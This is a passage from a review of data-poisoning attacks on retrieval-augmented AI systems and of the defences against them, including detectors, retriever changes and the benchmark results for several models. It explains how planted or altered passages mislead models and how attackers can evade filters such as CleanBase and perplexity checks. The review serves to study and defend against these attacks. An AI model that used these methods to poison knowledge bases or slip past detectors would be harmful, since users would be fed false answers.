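The fourth defence dilutes the planted texts by retrieving more passages. If the attacker has planted five texts and the system retrieves 50 passages, at least 45 are genuine, so the planted fraction ρ is at most 0.1. On HotpotQA, retrieving 50 passages cut the success rate from 99% to 41% for the black-box attack and from 94% to 43% for the white-box attack.

Zou and colleagues count this defence as a failure, which is fair, since the system would still give the attacker's answer to two questions in five. But it reduced the attack's success rate by far more than any of the other three defences they tested. It costs more to run because the model has to read ten times as much text for every question. The attacker can also respond by planting more texts, which raised the success rate again when the researchers tried it.

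Five planted passages out of 50 can matter so much because most of the other 45 probably don't answer the question. A passage about OpenAI's history or products is genuine and on topic, but it gives the model no reason to doubt a false name. The planted texts compete with the few passages that contain the right answer, though ρ counts all the others too. The system also joins all the passages into one text, so the model reads the false ones together. RobustRAG, which a later section covers, avoids this by answering from each passage separately.

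### One planted text

PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, which makes the attack easier to spot. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its texts outnumber those with the correct answer, which is hard to arrange in practice.

That goes too far, because Zou and colleagues found that a single black-box text placed among four genuine passages still succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions, 54% of HotpotQA and 44% of MS-MARCO questions. Zhang and colleagues offer a likely explanation themselves. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved five genuine passages for each, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which were truly relevant. For most questions, fewer than three were, so one false passage may face only one or two that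 contradict it.

CorruptRAG tries to discredit the correct answer by presenting it as out of date and the false one as newer, because models tend to favor recent information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as natural prose, which lets the text affect answers to related questions as well.

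A genuine correction has the same form. When a company changes its CEO, an accurate news report also implies that older pages are wrong, so a filter that rejected such claims would stop the system from learning about the change. The planted text also contains no command to the model, so a search for injected instructions is unlikely to detect it. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG succeeded more often than four earlier attacks and got past the four defences they tried.

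### Later detectors

Several later detectors refine the simple filters. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one that splits each text into parts and compares their perplexities, on the theory that genuine writing is consistent in quality. This comparison suits the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which puts a jumble of words before smooth prose. It would miss a text whose parts all have similarly high perplexity, so the detector also checks whether any single part's perplexity is unusually high. A text that is fluent throughout should pass both checks.

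*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes another detector, which measures the length of each passage's vector. Some retrievers score passages by the dot product, which grows with both the vector's length and its closeness to the question, so an attacker can gain from an unusually long vector. PoisonedRAG doesn't depend on long vectors. When Zou and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which ignores length, the black-box attack succeeded on 93–100% of the questions.

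RevPRAG, which Tan, Luan and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for signs of planted text in the answering model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't see these numbers. FilterRAG, from 2025, instead checks the retrieved passages for statistical properties that separate planted ones from genuine ones. Both approaches rely on regularities in known attacks, which a new style of planted text may not share.

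CleanBase returns to the idea behind duplicate removal but compares meanings instead of characters. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, observed that texts planted for the same question have very similar vectors. Their method works on the whole knowledge base before anyone asks a question:

1. Link each document to the ten documents whose vectors are closest to its own.
2. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Keep only links with a similarity above τ = μ + 2.5σ.
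3. Flag every document that belongs to a clique, which is a group of at least three documents that all have links to each other.

Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with two detectors that check each document separately for injected instructions. The table gives averages over six knowledge bases.

| Detector | Genuine documents flagged | Black-box PoisonedRAG texts missed | White-box PoisonedRAG texts missed |
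|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

DataSentinel missed nearly all of PoisonedRAG's texts because they contain no instructions. For a similar reason, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected commands, reduced the black-box attack's success on Natural Questions only from 88% to 61%. PromptGuard caught more, but it flagged over a quarter of the genuine documents.

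CleanBase did much better. On HotpotQA, removing the documents it flagged cut PoisonedRAG's success from 97% to 6%. On Natural Questions, it caught roughly 450 of 500 black-box texts. It flagged only 1.8% of genuine documents there, but that was about 48,000. Jin and colleagues found that losing these documents barely affected the system's answers, because other documents contained the same information. That may be less true of a company's private files, where two contracts can be almost identical except for the one figure that matters.

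TrustRAG, which removes suspicious passages after each retrieval, also worked in their tests, cutting the success rate of both versions of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions to 1%. It has to run for every question, while CleanBase runs before the system goes into use.

### Attackers who know the detector

Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about CleanBase could evade it by planting fewer texts or making them less alike. Some of these attacks largely escaped detection, but they succeeded less often because PoisonedRAG benefits from having several similar texts in the results.

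CorruptRAG may avoid that trade-off. It plants a single text, which has no other planted texts for the same target to form a clique with, so CleanBase would flag it only if it closely resembled at least two other documents that also resembled each other. The bound that Jin and colleagues derive for missed texts also assumes at least three planted texts for each target. They tested nine attacks, but not CorruptRAG.

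In an October 2026 survey, *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the CleanBase paper for the claim that adaptive attacks such as white-box PoisonedRAG raised detectors' miss rates to roughly 96%. In that paper's main comparison, CleanBase's highest miss rate is 72.6%, for white-box texts on Natural Questions. Another detector, DataSentinel, has a miss rate of 96.0% for the same attack on a collection of financial texts.

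White-box PoisonedRAG is not adaptive in the sense defined earlier, either. Its attacker knows the retriever but not the detector, and Zou and colleagues designed it about two years before CleanBase existed. It escapes CleanBase partly by accident, because it fits each text to the question separately, which leaves the texts less similar to one another. CleanBase's 72.6% miss rate is therefore for an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it, and one who was might well do better.

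The mix-up also affects how to read the survey's wider findings. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on defences for RAG systems, 47 of them about keeping answers accurate and traceable to their sources. They had little concern about the adaptive testing in 51% of those 47, but the true share is lower if they also counted white-box PoisonedRAG as an adaptive attack in other papers. They had little concern about independence in only one of the 118 papers, because researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves. In 108 of the papers, the researchers reported that their defence improved protection.

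## What changing the retriever does and does not prevent

Instead of relying on the detectors in the previous section, an operator can change how the retriever scores passages so that planted text never reaches the top k. Two controlled studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree about keyword search. In one, adding a keyword score to a dense retriever kept out every planted pair of documents. In the other, a pure keyword retriever let in more planted text than a dense one. The difference is explained by which retriever the attacker was writing for.

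### Adding a keyword score

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents among 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. Each attack used one document of mostly legitimate text on the subject and another that carried harmful instructions. A program swapped up to 15% of the tokens in each document to adjust its vector. For the harmful document, the program chose swaps to bring the vector close to that of the target question.

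The retriever returned five documents per question, either by vector closeness alone or by the weighted sum from the first section, where α is the weight of the dense score. An attack succeeded only if the retriever returned both documents for the target question and returned them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, so that they stayed hidden.

| Attack tuned to | α | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and hidden |
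|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 1.0 (dense only) | 19 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Vectors | 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0 of 50 at each | 0 of 50 at each |
| Vectors and keywords | 0.7 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Vectors and keywords | 0.5 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Vectors and keywords | 0.3 | 25 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

A program that swaps words only to move a vector is not designed to choose the words in the question. Suppose a planted document has a rescaled dense score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1, while a genuine post has 0.8 and 0.9. With α = 0.7, the planted document scores 0.73 and the genuine post 0.83. Five such posts would push the planted document out of the results, and a security forum has many posts that use the question's words.

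By Thornton's full definition, attack success fell from 6% to 0%, a difference of three attacks. He describes this as a fall from 38% to 0%, but the 38% counts only retrieval of the pair. With no successes in 50 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Counting only the attacks that retrieved both documents may also miss some harm. The dense retriever returned at least one of the two documents in 36 of the 50 attacks, and Thornton doesn't report that figure for the hybrid. In a separate test of 15 scenarios, he gave the documents directly to five language models. The pair led to harmful output in 47% of scenarios for GPT-5.3 and 93% for Llama 4. The mostly legitimate document never did so by itself, and he did not test the harmful document alone.

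### Why no attack succeeded on Wikipedia

Thornton also reports that none of 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles succeeded. Here the retriever returned both planted documents every time, with or without keywords. The attacks failed only because the documents didn't stay hidden, since the retriever also returned them for 92–100% of the harmless questions on average.

An encyclopaedia contains little about computer security, so the planted documents were probably among the closest matches for any question that touched on it. That works against an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it is nearly ideal for one who wants as many people as possible to read the text.

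### Writing for both scores

In the last three rows of the table, the program also tuned documents for keywords, and the hybrid retriever returned both planted documents in every attack. This test used a sample of 2,000 forum posts, about a thirtieth of the full collection, so the planted documents had far fewer competitors. Thornton also tried inserting keywords without tuning the two scores together, and this failed in all 25 settings. He argues that keyword stuffing makes a document easier to spot, but that doesn't explain why the retriever left it out.

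He recommends giving the dense score at most half the weight, but his figures don't support that limit. Attacks tuned only to vectors failed just as completely at α = 0.7, and attacks tuned to both scores succeeded least often there. The difference between 5 and 11 successes out of 25 could be chance, but it counts against his advice. He also did not measure how the weights affect ordinary search quality.

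An attacker may not need to tune the planted text. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents that contained the user's question. Their hybrid retriever combined BM25 with an older vector method by reciprocal rank fusion. With one planted document per question, it put that document in the top ten for all 300 questions about scientific claims and for 89% of 323 questions about nutrition and medicine. With five planted documents per question, a newer dense retriever returned planted documents for every question in both sets.

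Extra planted documents mainly pushed out genuine evidence. For the scientific claims, the hybrid's top ten included at least one relevant document for 66% of questions without an attack, 65% with one planted document and 55% with five.

Sung and colleagues found that an attacker didn't need the exact question to get a planted document retrieved. They took 162 longer questions and gave the attacker a few randomly chosen words from each. With two words, about a fifth of a question's useful words, a planted document reached the top ten results 40% of the time, rising to 90% with four words. A filter that rejected documents containing nearly all of a question's words stopped planted documents that copied the whole question. Stricter versions risked removing good results, since a good answer often repeats the question's words. The researchers measured only which documents the system retrieved,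 not how a model answered.

### A comparison of 432 configurations

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested every combination of seven choices:

- two question sets, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO
- three retrievers: BM25, a dense retriever, and a graph retriever that follows links between related documents
- two, three or five retrieved passages
- one knowledge base with planted text, two copies of which one had planted text, or two copies that both had it
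- passages of 512 or 768 tokens
- an overlap of 64 or 100 tokens between neighbouring passages
- two answering models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations. The questions were 100 pairs, each matching a HotpotQA question with a similar one from MS-MARCO. The researchers used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice and published the five largest effects for each measure. The table gives some of these in percentage points, and a dash means the effect was not among the five.

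| Change | Planted passage retrieved | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 | +9.8 |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 | +6.5 |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | – | – |
| MS-MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 | −8.8 |
| Adding a clean copy of the knowledge base | – | −4.4 | +6.0 |
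| Planting text in that copy too | – | +6.2 | −6.6 |

The choice of model affected attack success more than the choice of retriever did. A model could give the attacker's answer, give the correct answer or decline to answer. With the graph retriever, attack success fell by 14.3 points, while correct answers rose by 6.5 and refusals by 7.8, so more than half of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. The dense retriever reduced attack success by less, but it also reduced refusals and produced more correct answers.

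The results behind these averages differ widely between the question sets. On HotpotQA, planted passages reached the model almost every time at the larger retrieval depths, whichever retriever was used. The graph retriever kept out many more of them on MS-MARCO.

Retrieving five passages instead of two increased exposure in Pereira and colleagues' study. They planted one passage per question in each affected knowledge base, and the extra places made a low-ranked one more likely to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG's five planted texts already filled most of the top five, so retrieving more passages diluted them.

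BM25's poor result also depends on the attack. The planted passages opened with a sentence containing the question and repeated its key terms, and BM25 ranks such text highly. Thornton's documents were instead tuned to rank highly in vector search. SafeRAG's ranking of retrievers also changed with the kind of planted text, so none of these studies can show which retriever is safest in general.

Pereira and colleagues did not test a hybrid retriever, a reranker or an adaptive attacker, and they give no margins of error for their effects. They found that passage size and overlap made little difference, but they tried only two similar values of each.

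### Rerankers

A reranker scores relevance separately from the retriever, so text tuned to one dense retriever may do less well. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a small reranker reduced the share of attacks that reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger ones reduced it to about 68%. Combining a reranker with hybrid retrieval reduced it to 67.3%, but the attack still changed the model's answer 41.5% of the time.

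A reranker can also help the attacker, since it too ranks by relevance. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), the reranker moved the attacked document up the list in all seven prompt-injection attacks. The document reached about third place on average in four of them, but only seventh or eighth in the three that tune text with a model's internal gradients. The higher positions raised the average attack success by 16.5%, and passing only the top five passages to the generator then lowered it by 4.6%.

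One of the weaker three comes from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), where fluent tuned text outperformed earlier attacks on rerankers built from open language models. The attack's modest result in a longer pipeline suggests that success against a reranker alone may not carry over to a whole system.

### Ten passages among 8.8 million

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine dense retrievers against an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters. Their attack, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message as it is and adds a string of about 100 tokens. It tunes the string to bring the passage's vector close to those of some sample questions, by maximising

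(1/|Q|) · Σ E(q) · E(p)

where Q is the set of sample questions, E turns text into a vector and p is the whole passage. This is the same as aiming for the average question. A passage close to the average is likely to be close to many of the individual questions, including ones that the attacker hasn't seen.

The researchers added these passages to the 8.8 million in MS-MARCO. When the attacker knew the exact question, one planted passage, or about 0.11 per million, ranked first for all 50 questions on all nine retrievers.

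In a harder test, the attacker knew only the subject, such as Harry Potter, and had half of the questions about it. Ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the remaining questions on six of the nine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that ten passages make up at most 0.0001% of the collection, but ten in 8.8 million is slightly more, about 0.00011%. Questions on every subject at once were much harder to target. With 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for only 5–20% of them on most retrievers.

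Contriever, the retriever in PoisonedRAG's main tests, was unusually vulnerable. A single planted passage reached its top ten results for every question about the chosen subject. Retrievers that score by dot product were generally easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity, partly because the attack could produce very long vectors. Among the cosine retrievers, those that gave unrelated texts high similarity scores seemed easier to attack.

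Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested whether such passages changed a model's answers. They loaded the Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application, along with ten passages they had made for the MS-MARCO test. The application retrieved at least one of these passages for 13 of 20 questions, and 7 of the 20 answers turned negative about Harry. Without the tuned strings, the same message reached the model for only one question and changed no answers.

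The strings usually read as nonsense, so a perplexity filter worked well against the basic attack. When the researchers also tuned the strings for fluency, the attack kept most of its success. A filter on vector length was harder to evade. An attack adapted to it reached the top ten results for 9.6% of questions. The researchers did not test hybrid retrieval. Thornton's results suggest that a keyword score would weaken an attack tuned only to vectors, but that an attacker could tune for both.

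### One changed number

An employee can plant false text by changing one figure in a genuine document that the retriever already returns. The edit barely affects the document's score, much like the swapped name in the first section's example.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compared the vectors of 174 pairs of passages that differed in one number. The average cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one encoder and 0.9979 with another. On 100 pairs from US tax publications, the average was 0.9996 and the minimum was 0.9974. Changing an amount by $50,000 moved the vector no more than changing it by $1.

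Many encoders make a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. If an edit changes t of n tokens, and no token's vector moves by more than B, then

change in the passage's vector ≤ (t/n) · B

Changing 2 tokens out of 200 moves the average token vector by at most B/100, where B is the most that one token's vector can change. Patil presents this as a proof that no defence based on vectors can detect such edits. The proof assumes that the other 198 vectors don't change, but in modern encoders each token's vector depends on the words around it, so his measurements are better evidence.

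A record of provenance doesn't help either, because the employee has permission to edit the document. Patil proposes checking the numbers themselves:

1. Extract each number with the thing it describes, any qualifier and its unit, such as the standard tax deduction for a single filer, $15,000.
2. Look up the same item in a registry built from other documents.
3. Block the passage if its number disagrees with all the others. If a new document gives $15,500 and three sources give $15,000, none of the three agree with it.

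A calendar also flags changes outside the usual season, since the US tax agency announces new values in October or November.

The registry caught all 430 altered figures in a test on 2,742 passages from five tax publications, while a check based on vector similarity missed 82%. But Patil altered only items that appeared in at least two passages, which made up 86 of the registry's 199 items. The other 113 had no second source to check against, and a company's private files may have many more like them. The registry raised no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these contained no government figures, so the test gives little idea of how often it would flag genuine tax documents.

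Patil also tried seven ways to evade the check, and three worked. In all three, the number appeared in a form that the extraction step didn't recognise, so the registry never received it. The method also works only if most sources are honest. An employee who can edit every copy of a figure can change the value that the registry treats as correct.

### How fast search can raise the planted fraction

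Large systems rarely compare a question with every stored vector. They sort the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the question, which is much faster but misses some passages. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that this can favour an attacker. The planted passage lies very close to the question, so the search will probably find it, while some genuine passages may be in clusters it doesn't search.

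Suppose an exact search would return k passages, n of them planted. If the faster search finds all the planted passages but only a share r of the k − n genuine ones, the observed planted fraction is

ρ_obs = n / (n + r(k − n))

With one planted passage among five and r = 0.72,

ρ_obs = 1 / (1 + 0.72 × 4) = 1 / 3.88 ≈ 0.258

compared with 0.2 for an exact search. Mohanty and colleagues print 0.263, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.70. Either figure is above 0.214, the fraction at which part of their layered defence began to fail on Natural Questions.

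The formula assumes that nothing replaces the missing passages. A search usually fills the empty places with the next-best passages it finds, so the model still reads five passages and ρ stays at 0.2. But the replacements are less relevant and less likely to contain the right answer, so the formula is better read as the planted share of the passages that an exact search would have chosen.

A slightly wider search reduces this problem. Mohanty and colleagues divided the Natural Questions passages into 6,550 clusters. Searching only the nearest cluster found 72% of the passages that an exact search would return. Searching 16 clusters, or 0.24% of the total, found 98% and lowered ρ_obs to 0.203.

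## Advanced models given one false search result

Changing the retriever keeps out some planted passages, but the answering model still has to reject the rest. SafeRAG and PoisonedRAG tested models from 2024 or earlier, which read only the passages the system gave them. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gave more advanced models a search tool and let them search further whenever sources disagreed. When the first search put one false article above the genuine results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

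### Four invented webs

Shah and Ozgur had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds, each with its own organisations, laws and events. Together they contain 77 websites and 15,476 articles. The researchers made 43% of the sites unreliable and the rest reliable. They left out sites of middling reliability because models in a pilot test struggled to tell them from the others.

A model cannot answer from memory when the facts are invented. As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-5 each question four times without the search tool and dropped any question it got right at least twice. That left 587 questions about single facts, comparisons, timelines and evaluations.

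One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. The right answer, $2.5 million, appears in at least four articles on different sites. The false article gives $8.7 million and describes the true figure as a common error. No other article supports its claim, so a reader who compares a few sources can tell which figure to trust.

Each run went as follows:

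1. The model received the question and a short instruction to be sceptical, because some articles might contain errors or fabrications.
2. It searched. A hybrid retriever returned ten results, each with a title, a short extract and the site's name. In the attacked runs, the false article took first place in the first search.
3. The model could open articles and search again for up to 100 rounds.
4. It gave a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

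Six models answered every question ten times with the false article and ten times without it, for a total of 70,440 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 compared each answer with the correct one.

### How far accuracy fell

The last column divides the accuracy with the false article by the accuracy without it.

| | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
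| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Humans | 98% | 93% | 95% |

Only the first four models provide evidence of a collapse, because the other two almost never answered correctly even without the attack. Shah and Ozgur rule out badly formatted answers as the cause, but they don't explain why o4-mini failed on nearly every question when GPT-4o got more than a quarter of them right.

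The human result comes from 50 questions about one of the four worlds. The participants used the same search tool as the models, but the researchers told only the participants that the world was invented and that some articles might be plausible but false. Each question also appeared in both conditions, so a participant who saw both versions might have remembered the true answer. Shah and Ozgur present the result only as a check that the questions are answerable, and it does support that.

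### Searching, comparing and confidence

The researchers recorded every search and every article that a model opened. The records show three kinds of failure.

The models searched only slightly more when one of the search results was false. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page openings per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

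The models also compared sources poorly. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles about the penalty, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. When asked about the order of some regulatory events, it used its tools 162 times and got the order wrong. On another question, o1 used its tools ten times and then replied that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. More searching alone would therefore not have been enough.

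Finally, the models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell, so an operator couldn't have used it to pick out the misled answers. If it had been well calibrated, answers given at 90% confidence would have been right about nine times in ten.

### What the design leaves open

Because the worlds are invented, models have no knowledge of their own to check the false article against. Questions about this morning's news or a company's private files are similar. The results are a poor guide to questions such as who runs OpenAI, which a model may be able to answer without any documents.

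Shah and Ozgur also wrote each false article for its question and always placed it first in the search results. A real attacker would have to get the article ranked first, so the test measures only the harm after a successful attack on the search engine. The fall in accuracy is also not an attack success rate, because some of the wrong answers may have had other causes. Claude marked whether each wrong answer repeated a false claim, but the published results include only accuracy.

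The researchers suspect that models trust the first result too much, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested the false article only as the first result. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using agents that search many times and then write a long report. The agents endorsed a false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading documents came first in the results, 65.5% when spread through the list and 64.5% when last. This suggests that rank matters mainly because it affects whether an agent sees a document at all.

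All six models in the Synthetic Web test came from OpenAI, which has since released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers have withheld the full set of articles because the method could produce misinformation in bulk, so nobody else can run the same test on newer models.

### Models released in 2026

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested 2026 models that read the news and forecast share prices, elections, sports results and economic figures. For each question, they had a language model write one report of an invented event, with no instructions to the forecasting model. They placed the report first among five passages and compared the resulting forecast with one made without the report.

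Their main measure is the share of opposing forecasts that the article turned round:

reversal = Pr[ sign(y₁) = a | sign(y₀) = −a ]

Here a is the direction the attacker wants (+1 or −1), y₀ is the forecast without the false article, and y₁ is the forecast with it. If the attacker wanted to turn 100 upward forecasts down and 80 of them changed direction, the reversal rate would be 80%. For the yes-or-no questions on prediction markets, a reversal means the forecast crossed 50%.

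| Model | Stock forecasts reversed | Prediction-market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

Some stock forecasts are so close to zero that they change direction by chance. When the researchers ran the same question twice with no false article, 17% of the opposing forecasts reversed.

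A forecasting system is supposed to respond to relevant news, so these rates don't by themselves show bad judgement. Zhang and Stadie therefore also tested genuine articles in the same position. These changed 22% of the stock decisions, while the false articles changed 64%, and they attribute the difference to the invented claims. But relevance may explain part of the gap, because each false article addressed its question directly, while the genuine articles were ones the system had not retrieved.

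The models could not reliably tell which reports were invented. When four models were shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, a hint no real system receives, they found it 94% of the time. Models that had read the false article among five passages questioned the event only 6% of the time when explaining their forecasts.

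More thorough searching made exposure to the false article more likely. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, in which eight or ten agents search separately, and let them search a fixed archive. At least one agent found the false article in 88–90% of runs, compared with 17% for a hybrid retriever that searched once. In one of the systems, a supervising model reviews the agents' forecasts. It noted weak sourcing in 29% of the runs with the false article placed in the results. However, it could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

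One misleading document was again usually enough when Zhu and colleagues tested agents on 100 research tasks. No report endorsed the chosen false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding up to four more raised that average by less than seven percentage points.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw them partway through, and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing the report. Doing more research after seeing the documents apparently gave agents a chance to find contrary evidence, which many of the models in the Synthetic Web test never looked for.

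The agents also had the means to recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools had all judged it false, and three of those five models then powered the agents. Asking the agents to verify their evidence lowered adoption in one system from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

### Health questions that models can often answer

A model's own knowledge might protect it from false claims better than a search does. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* with 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, including whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Six models answered the questions first with no document and then with one. Some documents were real web pages that contradicted the medical consensus.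 Others were fabricated, and the most effective of these were articles that a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer.

The table gives the share of responses that agreed with the medical evidence when the researchers phrased the question neutrally.

| Model | General: no document | General: misleading page | General: fabricated article | COVID: no document | COVID: misleading page | COVID: fabricated article |
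|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 43% | 3% | 86% | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 38% | 4% | 86% | 70% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 36% | 1% | 86% | 66% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 63% | 34% | 1% | 86% | 62% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 67% | 35% | 2% | 95% | 64% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 38% | 0% | 91% | 58% | 19% |

On the general questions, knowing the answer gave almost no protection against a fabricated article. GPT-5 answered 82% correctly without a document and 3% after reading one. Misleading web pages about COVID-19, however, barely affected it. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily to resist pandemic misinformation. The models had probably also seen many more articles refuting false claims about COVID-19 than articles refuting the claim that duct tape removes warts. The figures without a document are rough because there were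 so few questions, and GPT-5's 82% could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 96%.

A model that reads only one document sees no other text that contradicts it. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a helpful document along with the fabricated one, its agreement with the right answer rose from 2% to 39% with the helpful document first and 45% with it second, on general questions worded to favour the right answer. With eight helpful passages out of ten, agreement was close to 100%. True evidence therefore helped a great deal when the model was given it, although one helpful document did not fully offset one fabricated one. The Synthetic Web agents also had true evidence available, but they had to search for it and choose to read it.

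### Asking a model to use what it knows

Several defences try to make a model use its own knowledge against the retrieved passages. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested three of them and describe how each works:

- **AstuteRAG** has the model reconcile the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before it answers. For the question about OpenAI's CEO, it would consider the planted claim about Tim Cook alongside what it remembers about Sam Altman.
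- **InstructRAG** adds instructions that tell the model to evaluate the passages critically.
- **TrustRAG** groups similar passages together and removes those that seem inconsistent with the model's knowledge or with the other passages.

All three can fail if the attacker gives the model a reason to reject the answer it would otherwise give. DenialRAG does this with one passage of at most 100 words that supports a false answer and disputes the correct one. Earlier attackers mostly avoided the correct answer because they thought mentioning it would lead the model to give it. In a test on four models, removing the dispute lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17 points.

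Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives DenialRAG's success rate, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 87% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 79% | 51% | 48% |
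| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 48% | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% | 41% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 22% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 52% | 23% | 26% | 51% |

InstructRAG helped the four newer models much more than the two small open ones, perhaps because the newer models are better at following instructions. AstuteRAG almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but gave DeepSeek-V4 Flash almost no protection. An operator would therefore have to test a defence on the model they use.

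TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success to 1% in the CleanBase researchers' tests, where the attacker planted five texts. It did far worse in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, where the attacker planted only one. They suggest that such a filter has trouble catching a passage that explains its conflict with the model's knowledge. Another reason may be that a single planted text leaves no near-copies for TrustRAG to group. On GPT-5.2, TrustRAG reduced DenialRAG's success from 69% to 41%, but it reduced the success of a single ordinary PoisonedRAG text only from 54% to 50%.

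As in PoisonedRAG's tests, the researchers counted any response that contained the false answer as a successful attack, so the success rates may be too high. They also measured only attack success, so their results don't show how many questions the defences make models get wrong that they would otherwise answer correctly.

### Does greater capability bring resistance?

More capable models did better in some of these tests. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four cheaper models with four they call frontier models, and all five attacks succeeded less often on the frontier models. DenialRAG's average success rate was 84% on the cheaper group and 53% on the frontier group. In the health study, GPT-5 resisted the fabricated COVID-19 articles better than any other model. In the Synthetic Web tests, GPT-5 also gave the most correct answers after the attack, although o3 kept a larger share of its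 original accuracy.

Other results show no such advantage. All six models in the health study failed almost completely on the general questions, and the four models that answered the prediction-market questions were within four points of one another. Zhu and colleagues compared three models with scores of 22, 34 and 44 on a general index of capability. Their published averages and gaps imply that the middle model adopted the fewest false conclusions in both agent systems, at 60% in one and 50% in the other, while the strongest model adopted 65% and 60%. In SafeRAG, smaller models even seemed safer than larger ones, though mainly against false warnings that contained an instruction.

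Models with similar accuracy on ordinary questions can also differ widely on misleading ones. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), four models scored within 8 points of one another on well-formed news questions but as much as 51 points apart when the question contained a false premise.

The results for OpenAI's models come closest to a comparison over time. The table shows attack success without a defence, averaged over Zhurekbay and colleagues' three question sets, with one planted text per question.

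| Planted text | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| Disputes the correct answer (DenialRAG) | 52% | 69% | 40% |
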